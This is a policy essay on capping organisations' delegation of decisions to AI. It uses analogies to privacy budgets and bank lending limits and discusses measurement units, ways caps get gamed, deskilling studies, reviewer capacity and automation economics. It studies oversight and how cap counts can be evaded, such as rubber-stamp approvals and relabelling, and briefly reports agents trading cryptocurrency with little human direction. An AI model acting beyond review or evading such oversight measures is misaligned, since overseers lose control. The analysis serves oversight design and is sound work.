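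Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in academic work. But in one day the software could send two new words at 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji and one search lookup, for a total of 16. Each day it added a new allowance, and it had no lifetime limit. After t days the loss could reach 16t, or 5,840 in a year, so there was no bound in the long run. (The feature for links didn't seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum was 6 a day there and 14 on iPhones.)

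An allowance that renews forever limits the rate of privacy loss, even if it is labelled a budget in Apple's software. The limit wasn't strict, because unused allowance rolled over. A customer who typed no emoji for 20 days and then used 20 in ten languages would have had ten of them sent in the next report and ten in the one after. Rollover doesn't change the long-run maximum of 16t, which already includes every day's allowance, but it lets much more than one day's allowance be used at once.

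Apple could also change the settings without telling anyone. Tang and colleagues found that Apple had doubled the daily number of new words between two versions of the Mac software. A test version of the next iPhone software raised the total daily allowance by at least 29.

In Apple's defence, the reports carry no user or device identifiers, which should make it hard to combine a year of them into a profile of one person. Tang and colleagues leave open how much this helps. A daily reset would also make sense if data stopped being sensitive overnight, just as a daily limit makes sense for a chemical that the body clears by morning. Emoji data might nearly fit that description, but this is much less plausible for health data, which Apple added in 2017.

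### Australia's limit on loans to landlords

In December 2014 Australia's bank regulator, APRA, told banks to keep growth in their housing loans to investors (people who buy homes to rent out) to about 10% a year. It was worried that speculative buying was pushing up house prices and that a later fall would make indebted households cut their spending. The limit applied to growth in each bank's total investor loans over the previous 12 months. Because it was a percentage, growth in one year increased the amount allowed in the next. A bank growing at exactly 10% a year would double its investor loans in just over seven years.

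The 10% limit was a compromise. *Briefing on Macroprudential Options for Housing Lending*, a set of internal papers from Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), shows that staff first considered a range of 3% to 8%. The bottom of the range was the current growth rate of household income, and the top was a little below that of investor lending, which was nearly 10%. Officials settled on 10% because they didn't want to halt the market suddenly, and because some banks would stay well below the limit, which would keep total growth nationally below 10%.

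When APRA announced the 10% figure in its letter *Reinforcing Sound Residential Mortgage Lending Practices* (2014), it said the figure was "not intended as a hard limit". Banks well above it could expect closer supervision and might have to hold more capital. In early 2015 supervisors asked banks for plans to comply and agreed timetables with some of them. By August the four largest banks were treating 10% as a hard limit. *Macroprudential Limits on Mortgage Products* (2021), an RBA research paper, finds that banks took two quarters to react. Their systems couldn't yet control growth in one type of loan, and some banks weren't sure how APRA defined the limit or over what period it applied.

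Banks complied mainly by charging investors more, at first about a quarter of a percentage point. The RBA's *Assessing the Effects of Housing Lending Policy Measures* (2018) estimates that the limit and related measures cut new investor loan approvals by around 13% in the first year. Lending to people buying their own homes rose by about the same amount, so total new lending hardly changed. This was acceptable to APRA, which wanted fewer risky loans and had not limited the total. There was also some leakage, which is when the limited activity moves to a form, firm or country that the limit doesn't count. Lenders outside APRA's supervision grew more than twice as fast as the banks, although they still had less than 5% of the market.

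The limit was hardest on small banks that had been growing quickly. A bank with few investor loans that was growing at 20% had to halve its growth, while a large one at 9% could carry on. For a while this stopped some smaller banks from winning customers from the big ones.

In March 2017 APRA added a second limit, which capped interest-only loans at 30% of each bank's new housing loans in any quarter. Banks reacted at once because the wording was clearer and their systems had improved by then. But a bank can meet a limit on a share without making fewer of the restricted loans. If 40 of its 100 new loans are interest-only, it can get below 30% by making 34 more loans of other kinds. Banks above the limit did expand their other lending, though they also made fewer interest-only loans. An office with a cap on the share of decisions made by AI could similarly meet it by adding trivial decisions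 for people to make.

### Landlords who became owner-occupiers

The higher interest rate gave landlords a reason to tell their bank that they now lived in the property. Borrowers had reclassified A$32.5 billion of loans by November 2015 (Mitchell, *Investors switch $32 billion worth of home loans in five months*, 2016), and the net figure was A$59 billion by September 2017 (RBA, *Financial Aggregates September 2017*, 2017).

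Relabelling even a small share of a bank's loans could have hidden growth above the limit. If a bank's investor loans grow from A$100 billion to A$112 billion, their 12% growth exceeds the 10% limit. If A$2 billion of them are relabelled as owner-occupier loans, measured growth falls to 10%, although the bank has lent just as much. APRA prevented this by ignoring such switches when it measured growth, and from July 2015 it collected monthly figures on them. The RBA made a similar correction to its published growth rates.

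Many of the switches were probably honest. Some borrowers had moved into their properties years earlier and had no reason to report it until it saved them money. If so, some owner-occupiers had been counted as investors in the starting figures for the limit.

Changing a definition can have as large an effect as relabelling. The RBA's *Updates to the Financial Aggregates* (2019) describes new reporting rules under which only a loan for the borrower's main home counts as owner-occupied. Loans for holiday homes moved into the investor category, and investors' share of housing credit rose by 5 percentage points. If that share had been a third before the change, investor lending would have appeared to grow by 15% without any new loans. APRA had already lifted its 10% limit by then, so the reclassification didn't put any bank in breach.

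APRA had always meant the limit to be temporary. In April 2018, its chairman explained in *Embedding Sound Residential Mortgage Lending Practices* (Byres, 2018) that banks now checked more carefully whether borrowers could repay, and that investor lending had slowed. From July, APRA lifted the limit only for banks that had stayed below 10% for six months and whose boards vouched for their lending standards. By then, investor lending across the country was growing at less than 2% a year, so the limit no longer constrained most banks.

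### A checklist for the account

Anyone who writes a cap on delegation for the benefits office has to settle five matters before the count starts.

1. Who fixes the baseline, and for what date? If the office learns of the cap in advance, it can raise its AI share from 20% to 30% before the count begins. With a baseline of 30%, a share of 40% uses 10 point-months a month instead of 20, so the budget of 200 lasts 20 months instead of 10. An outside body should fix the baseline, at a date before anyone announced the cap. The 1977 air law did this for large plants by counting from 1975.

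2. Does the window roll or reset? A cap of 5 points per calendar year lets the office add 5 points in December and another 5 in January. A rolling 12 months doesn't. A cumulative budget should start again only if the harm has healed, and staff who have not decided a case for years don't get the skill back on 1 January.

3. Does unused room carry over? In a cumulative budget with no reset, it simply stays available. The UK's arguments over surplus carbon allowances arose because its budgets cover five years each. Carrying room over makes little sense for a speed limit, since five years without growth would then allow a jump of 25 points, far more than staff might be able to check. If some flexibility is necessary, the rule should also set a maximum for any single year.

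4. Who classifies? The office gains if it can record an AI decision as a human one, much as a subcontractor at Fukushima gained from covering dosimeters with lead. But some reclassifications will be correct, so a ban on them would make the record worse. The office could publish every change of label and keep counting the decisions under the old one until an outside auditor has checked a sample.

5. Who may revise the total? If a better method of measurement changes today's figure, the office should recalculate the baseline by the same method, or the correction will look like growth or hide it. Raising the limit itself is a policy decision. The office shouldn't make it alone, because it will notice the cost of a tight limit every day and may not notice the cost of a loose one for years.

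## What to count: measures of delegation to AI

Delegation to AI has no agreed unit like the millisievert for radiation limits or the tonne for carbon budgets. Without one, the benefits office could set its baseline and time window and still argue over whether a given decision counts toward the total.

Delegation, as defined earlier, depends on whether a person able to change a decision reviews it before it takes effect. A workable test for an inspector is to count a decision as delegated unless someone with the time to examine it, the information to judge it and the authority to change it reviews it first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight in much the same way, as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. They also point out that an organisation may have the capacity for oversight but forgo it because of cost or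 negligence. The test therefore requires that a proper review took place, not just that one was possible.

### Hard cases

Suppose a clerk signs off on 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes six minutes, the clerk has time to check only 80. The other 320 count as delegated, even though the clerk signed them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the clerk has stopped checking, since a careful clerk would also approve nearly everything from an AI that is nearly always right. The office can test the clerk by planting wrong decisions among the real ones. If the clerk approves 15 of 20 planted decisions, the office should treat about three quarters of the approvals as delegated.

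Another method tests what the reviewer understands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI developer and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. The benefits office could likewise ask a clerk to explain yesterday's refusals without AI, though a clerk who does well in an interview may still have no time to think on an ordinary day.

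A manager who picks one of three plans drafted by an AI is in the same position as the recruiter with the AI shortlist. The manager makes the final choice, provided they know enough to reject all three, but the decision to leave out other plans counts as delegated unless someone checks it. This pattern is common in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a programming agent built on the company's Claude models. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. When Claude stopped work on its own, it most often did so (35% of the time) to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed.

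Agents can also start other agents. If a person approves a project and one agent then launches 50 more, the person has reviewed one decision. Under the definition, whatever the 50 do without further review by a person counts as delegated, even if another AI checks it. Counting only the agents that people start could miss most of the activity at heavily automated companies. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption from Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude launches most of them. Cherny put Anthropic at the third step and "pushing toward 4".

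A spam filter meets the definition too, since it diverts messages before anyone reviews them. If an office's staff make all 1,000 of its real decisions and a filter blocks 9,000 messages, AI makes 90% of the decisions by count. Exempting spam filters by name would tempt companies to call other systems spam filters. Spam filters should instead be included in the baseline, since most offices had one long before anyone proposed a cap, and each blocked message should get a tiny weight. The weight should be larger if the filter can block an appeal against a refused benefit.

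The remaining difficulty is deciding when a decision takes effect. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's instructions) compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene, which doesn't require approving every step. That is reasonable for a programmer who tests code before releasing it, because edits to a draft have not yet taken effect. But if an agent sends a letter refusing someone a benefit, interrupting it a minute later is too late. A decision should therefore be counted when it reaches someone outside the team or becomes hard to undo.

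### Six possible units

| Unit | What it captures | Who holds the data | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | How much of the deciding AI does | The organisation that makes the decisions | Add trivial human decisions, or have someone approve without looking |
| Share of working hours | How much work AI does | Employers and AI companies | Use faster AI, which does the same work in less time |
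| Length of unsupervised runs | How long AI acts before anyone responds | AI companies, for their own products | Add pointless stops, or split the work among several agents |
| Money or assets controlled | Economic power | Banks, brokers and company accounts | Have a person press the button on payments that AI chose |
| Number of irreversible actions | Harm that nobody can undo | The organisation, and in part the AI company | Call an action reversible because someone could undo it in theory |
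| Share of code or research done by AI | Automation of AI development | AI developers | Change what "done by AI" means |

The share of decisions is closest to the definition, but measuring it depends on an honest record of who reviewed what. Working hours are easier to log. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for each hour that employees worked, which puts AI's share of working hours at 86%. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the figure excludes fully autonomous agents. But if the same agents did the same work twice as fast, the ratio would drop to three to one and AI's share to 75%, even though people would make no more of the decisions.

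The same study is more useful for what it implies about review, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not cover whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If a company thinks it matters, the easiest way to shorten the wait is to let agents act without asking, which delegates decisions that a person would have reviewed.

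Run length has a similar weakness to working hours. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic warns that faster models and helper agents both shorten turns. If ten agents work in parallel for six minutes, they do an hour's work, but the longest run is still six minutes.

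Money is harder to hide, because banks already record who may authorise a payment. In a sample of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), Anthropic found a group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, but an exchange could. But a cap on money would not cover decisions that have no price, such as who gets a visa or which news people see.

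Only 0.8% of the tool calls in that sample appeared irreversible. This offers limited reassurance, partly because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. The argument about gradual disempowerment also concerns a process that may be irreversible even though each step can be reversed, so a count of irreversible actions would look normal while the process was under way.

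The share of code or research done by AI matters most for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. This share depends heavily on how it is defined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite figures for August in which Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Anthropic would have been well under a 50% cap that counted only the work Claude leads, but well over one that counted all the work it collaborates on.

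The 26% figure doesn't measure delegation either. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that the person needn't understand the result. Some of that work would pass the test of time, information and authority, but presumably not all of it.

Counting lines of code also overstates gains in productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says productivity almost certainly rose by less. In a March poll of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects even that was too high.

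### Weighting decisions by their consequences

If every decision counts equally, changing an address counts as much as removing a family's income. Suppose the benefits office sorts its 1,000 daily decisions into three classes and gives each class a weight.

| Class | Weight | Decisions a day | Made by AI | AI's share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 900 | 800 | 89% |
| Moderate | 10 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
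| Major | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

By count, AI makes 831 of the 1,000 decisions, or 83.1%. The weighted index divides the weight of AI's decisions by the weight of all decisions:

(800 × 1 + 30 × 10 + 1 × 100) / (900 × 1 + 90 × 10 + 10 × 100) = 1,200 / 2,800 = 42.9%.

If the office then hands three more major decisions a day to AI, the count rises by 0.3 points, to 83.4%, which an inspector would probably dismiss as noise. The index rises by 10.7 points, to 53.6%. Under a cap of 5 points in any 12 months, the office would have broken the rule if the cap applied to the index, but used almost none of its allowance if it applied to the count.

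Weights also make padding less effective. If staff add 200 trivial decisions of their own, AI's share by count falls from 83% to 69%, but the index falls only from 42.9% to 40%. If the office adds 9,000 spam messages with a weight of 0.01 each, AI's share by count rises to 98%, but the index rises only to 44.6%.

Somebody has to choose the weights, and the index depends heavily on that choice. For the same office, the original index would be 18% if a major decision had a weight of 1,000 instead of 100, and 71% if the weights were 1, 3 and 10. An official who wanted a low reading could defend the larger weights as a sign of how seriously the office takes major decisions. Relabelling decisions could also distort the index. AI now makes four major decisions, and if the office called them moderate, the index would show a rise of 3.9 points instead of 10.7.

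Some weighted indexes already exist, though they serve a different purpose. Anthropic estimates how exposed each occupation is to AI by giving full weight to tasks people hand over entirely and half weight to tasks where AI assists, then weights the average by the time each task takes. In an earlier report, from January 2026, it weighted tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance within the job. Neither method would suit the benefits office. The time a task takes is a poor guide to its consequences, since an agent can approve a ruinous payment as quickly as a small one. The half weight for assistance would also treat a careful reviewer the same as a clerk who approves everything.

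I think the office should report the three classes separately and cap each one. The office would have to rank decisions by importance, but nobody would have to decide whether a major decision is worth 10 routine ones or 1,000. Handing over three more major decisions would raise AI's share of that class from 10% to 40%, an obvious change. An outside auditor would still have to check how the office sorted decisions into classes. A single index is convenient for comparing offices, as long as someone outside them fixes the weights in advance.

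Some evidence suggests that an unweighted average would make delegation look less concerning than it is. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A measure that mixes easy and hard work will hide this difference, although complexity isn't the same as importance.

### Activity and influence

Most published data on AI use measure activity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI agent for programming and office work. Fewer than 1% of active users with individual accounts used Codex in a four-week period, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models write). Among business customers, the figures were 17.3% of users and 63.3% of tokens. Among OpenAI's own staff, who face no limits on use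 and aren't typical of other users, Codex produced 99.8% of tokens.

The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That doesn't mean AI's influence over the research grew fiftyfold, because part of the increase came from the switch from chat to agents.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes a little closer by classifying the kind of request. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that directive use, in which people hand over a whole task, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. That is 1.5 percentage points a month, faster than the office in the earlier example. But Anthropic (2026) reported that collaborative use had increased slightly by February 2026. A provider's average also changes when customers with different habits join. And a request to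 translate a document counts as automated even if the user reads the translation before sending it and so hasn't delegated anything.

The June 2026 edition of the Index suggests that changing products can quickly alter how much people delegate. When people produced blog posts and articles, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt (Anthropic, 2026). About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. If a company moved its staff from chat to agents, its measured delegation could therefore rise several points in a month, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

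The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an independent evaluator, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By Anthropic's account, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. In practice, people delegated much less. When METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The comparison is loose, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long Claude ran. METR's figure is useful as a warning because it shows how much people could delegate, but it would be the same if nobody used the model. The same is true of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

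Measuring influence requires identifying whose choices determined the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attempts this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The planning share matters more, because someone who sets the goal and leaves the method to AI keeps most of the influence over the outcome.

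Even this probably overstates people's role, since some of the planning decisions credited to them may have been choices from Claude's own list of proposals. The study also leaves out work that runs without anyone taking part. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and delegation is likely to be greatest there.

Another possible measure is how often people step in, but a drop in interventions is ambiguous. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because there was less to correct or because they were checking less closely. Usage logs alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but planting errors and seeing whether people catch them would.

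Surveys have the opposite problem, because people may not notice what they are losing. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Those who delegated more said they were learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even when people say they are learning. Staff numbers also change slowly, so a firm can hand over much of its work while its headcount hardly changes. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring.

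OpenAI has data on a wider range of firms. Its *Enterprise signals* describes the top 10% of its business customers by AI use as moving "from assistance to delegation". Part of its evidence is that 21% of weekly users at those firms use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. An agent with a plugin might draft a reply for someone to review or send it unasked, so plugin use, too, is a measure of activity. None of these studies reports what share of decisions at a firm or public body takes effect without review.

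The argument about gradual disempowerment suggests measuring a whole society's delegation to AI by how much its economy still depends on people's work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share would be better evidence that people have lost influence than any token count. But the fall might come very late, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide the loss while people were still getting richer.

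### Who can see the data

No single party can see enough to apply the test. An AI company sees what its model does but often not what happens next. Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests that a customer's agent sends, and an agent that looks autonomous may have a person checking its work later. Anthropic's overall estimate that people were involved in 73% of tool calls may be too high, because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The employer knows who reviewed what, but under a cap it would gain from overstating the reviews.

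An inspector would need both the AI company's logs and the employer's review records, plus a sample of planted errors. Where logs are missing, the inspector could examine the code that controls the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score an agent from this code without running the agent. This would show what the agent can do without asking for approval, but not how often it does so.

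Chan and colleagues recommend that AI developers start by tracking AI use in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems have permission to do. They suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps as industry totals, since companies may not want to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish several measures of how far AI has automated their research. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has proposed a value at which any of these measures would trigger a limit.

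## How much or how fast: setting the number for delegation

The right number for a cap on delegation depends on which harm the cap should prevent. People lose skills they stop using, so preventing that loss calls for a limit on the total delegated. Reviewers fall behind when AI produces decisions faster than they can check them, which calls for a limit on speed. An organisation may also reach a point where it can no longer take its work back from AI, and avoiding that point calls for a limit on the level of delegation.

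Researchers have measured lost skill in hospitals and laboratories, and an office can work out from its own staffing when its reviewers will fall behind. The evidence for a point of no return is weaker and so far comes mainly from mathematical models.

### Skills that people stop using

Much of the argument is about colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics have AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system, counting only examinations done without AI. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. This is a fall of 6 percentage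 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism of the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at looking.

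*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

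Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, which is within its margin of error and nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

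If skill does come back within months, current use matters more than the total, so a lifetime budget is the wrong limit. But nobody has tested whether skill comes back after years of reliance. The Norwegian doctors had each done between 69 and 312 examinations with AI. Neither study varied how much the doctors used AI, so there is still no estimate of how much skill they lose per point-month of delegation.

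Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help understood less and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly more efficient either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed. How much reasoning they had done themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that the harm depends on how people use AI, not only on whether they have it.

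These results support a minimum amount of practice better than they support a cap. The benefits office could require every clerk to decide ten cases a week without AI, and have someone check the answers. A cap on the office's AI share wouldn't guarantee that every clerk gets practice. With AI handling 40% of cases, every clerk might still decide plenty, or a few clerks might decide all the remaining cases while the others forget how. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, describes restoring practice as the most straightforward remedy for lost skill, at least in principle.

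A practice rule for existing staff does not help people the office never hires. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which junior work teaches people to do senior work, so automating junior tasks can disrupt the supply of skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes a similar assumption and finds that automation can lower overall welfare if society gives enough weight to the future. An employer has little reason to count that loss, since its future experts may train elsewhere.

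### The point of no return

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show how a person could become stuck. In their model someone has a skill θ between 0 and 1 and gives a share p of their tasks to an AI of skill a. Practice raises θ and disuse lowers it:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ],

where Δ sets how strongly unused skill fades. If p stays fixed, skill settles at

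θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp).

With Δ at 2, someone who delegates 20% of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates 50% ends up with 0.33. Skill falls as delegation rises, but there is no tipping point.

Problems start when people adjust p based on results, delegating more whenever the AI does better than they do. Their skill then fades, which makes the AI look even better by comparison. In the long run, they either do everything themselves with full skill or delegate everything and have no skill left. A small difference at the start can determine which outcome they reach.

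The same equations give a cap that removes the trap. If a rule keeps p below (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa), the person's skill eventually rises above the AI's, and they gradually return to doing the work themselves. With Δ at 2, the cap is 33% for an AI of skill 0.5, 11% for one of 0.8, 5% for one of 0.9, and zero for one that does the task perfectly. A cap meant to keep people better than the AI therefore becomes unworkable as AI improves. A more modest aim is to preserve a chosen amount of skill. In this model, a 20% cap preserves a skill of 0.67 however good the AI becomes.

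None of these percentages applies to a real office, because Huang and Vishnoi built their model to illustrate the problem and did not fit it to data. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) has the same limitation. In its simulations, people keep most of their unaided ability until AI capability reaches about 0.80 on the model's own scale, and lose it fastest at about 0.85. The threshold depends on the assumptions, and nobody knows where current AI models fall on that scale.

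An office can get a more useful figure from a drill in which it switches the AI off. Suppose its staff can handle one and a half times their normal caseload for a few weeks, and 60% of cases can't wait that long. If AI decides a share x of cases, the staff normally decide 1 − x and could stretch to 1.5(1 − x). They can cover the urgent cases only if

1.5(1 − x) ≥ 0.6, so x ≤ 60%.

The office can defend this level threshold because it can measure both inputs. It has to repeat the drill every year or so, since staff who are out of practice will be able to take on less extra work.

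### What the reviewers can keep up with

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI decision-making that the available people and tools can check properly. Suppose 1,000 AI decisions a day need a check before they take effect. The office has 18 reviewers, and at six minutes a check each can do 80 a day, so its capacity is 1,440. If the number that need checking grows by a fraction g each month, capacity runs out after

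t = ln(1,440/1,000) / ln(1 + g) months.

At 5% a month, this is about seven and a half months.

New reviewers take a year to train, so anyone the office hires today is no help until month 12. The present 18 have to last until then:

1,000 × (1 + g)¹² ≤ 1,440, so g ≤ 1.44^(1/12) − 1, or about 3.1% a month.

If growth continues at 5% anyway, 1,796 decisions a day will need checking by month 12, and 356 of them will go unchecked. The office will have delegated those 356 decisions without anybody choosing to.

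| Monthly growth | Capacity lasts, with 18 reviewers | With 36 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 months | 53 months |
| 3.1% | 12 months | 35 months |
| 5% | 7.5 months | 22 months |
| 10% | 4 months | 11 months |

Growth of 3.1% a month is 44% a year. If the office's caseload is constant and the same proportion of AI decisions always needs checking, that growth would take the AI share of decisions from 20% to 28.8% in a year. The cap of 5 points in any 12 months from the earlier example is therefore stricter than the reviewers require, at least in the first year.

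Growth of 3.1% is sustainable only if the number of reviewers grows just as fast. The office needs 26 reviewers after one year, about 37 after two and about 111 after five. If it trains only eight new reviewers every year, the load overtakes them in month 33. Naito (2026) proves in *Flow-by-Flow* that a load growing by a constant percentage always overtakes a staff growing by a constant number. At 5% growth, doubling the staff delays that point by 14 months, and delaying it another 14 months requires doubling the staff again.

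Naito defines the load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If the average check takes seven minutes instead of six, capacity falls to 1,234 checks a day and the safe pace drops from 3.1% to 1.8% a month. An office under pressure will be tempted to shorten the checks. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

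Reviewers may also complete a check but do it poorly. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a real system would make, so the effect may differ in size in practice. Even so, the office should calculate its capacity from the errors its reviewers catch rather than the forms they sign.

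AI could do some of the checking. The office can plant errors and measure how many the AI finds, as it would with a clerk, so Naito's objection that people would have to verify the checker seems too strict. If AI could safely take over half the checks, the present staff would last as long as 36 reviewers do in the table.

All these figures assume steady growth, which an office can ensure only if it controls how much work comes in. In December 2025 Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A jump like that would immediately use up the reviewers' 44% spare capacity. Naito proposes capping the amount of work admitted for review. In simulations with assumed figures, this delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone, and Naito describes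 it as a way to gain time.

### The economics of going slowly

Economists have asked whether a government should slow automation even if it will eventually benefit everyone. Their models produce numbers, although they deal mostly with lost income and barely address lost control.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, assume that automation raises all wages in the long run and that displaced workers are slow to move to other kinds of work. From American data on routine jobs, they estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers do so each year. These workers' incomes fall by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recover by 2025. The best policy would have been a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% in the first decade, then phased out. It would have turned a welfare loss of 1% to 3% for the affected workers into no loss, or a gain of up to 1%.

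Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slowing technological progress. A small tax on using a technology reduces output only slightly, because it mainly discourages uses that were barely worthwhile, while slower progress makes every use less productive. A cap on delegation is closer to the tax, since the technology keeps improving. But a cap raises no revenue to share with the people who lose out, unless the government sells permits to delegate.

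They also apply the model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. Under the best policy, tariffs would still have been at a quarter of their original level after ten years. A cut as fast as the real one would have made sense only if 20% of workers changed jobs each year, and only about 3% did. As on the electricity grid, the safe speed depends on how fast the rest of the system responds.

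Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers can't easily borrow to get through the bad years. Firms ignore this and automate too fast, so slowing them down is worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and reaches roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time until the transition is half complete from 16 years to 22. Social welfare rises by 0.20%. Workers in automated jobs gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi had put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

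*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) fixes the final amount of automation and varies only the speed. Displaced workers queue for retraining, and when the queue gets too long, some leave the workforce for good. The best speed is slower than the market's, but it rises with retraining capacity. Levy Yeyati therefore argues against relying on a speed limit alone and would expand retraining so that adoption can go faster. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, since an office that trains more of them can safely delegate faster.

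All three models support a temporary brake. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best tax on robots is zero because its long-run harm to investment outweighs its benefit to equality. None of these results supports a permanent ceiling on delegation, but none of the models includes a danger that increases as the ceiling rises.

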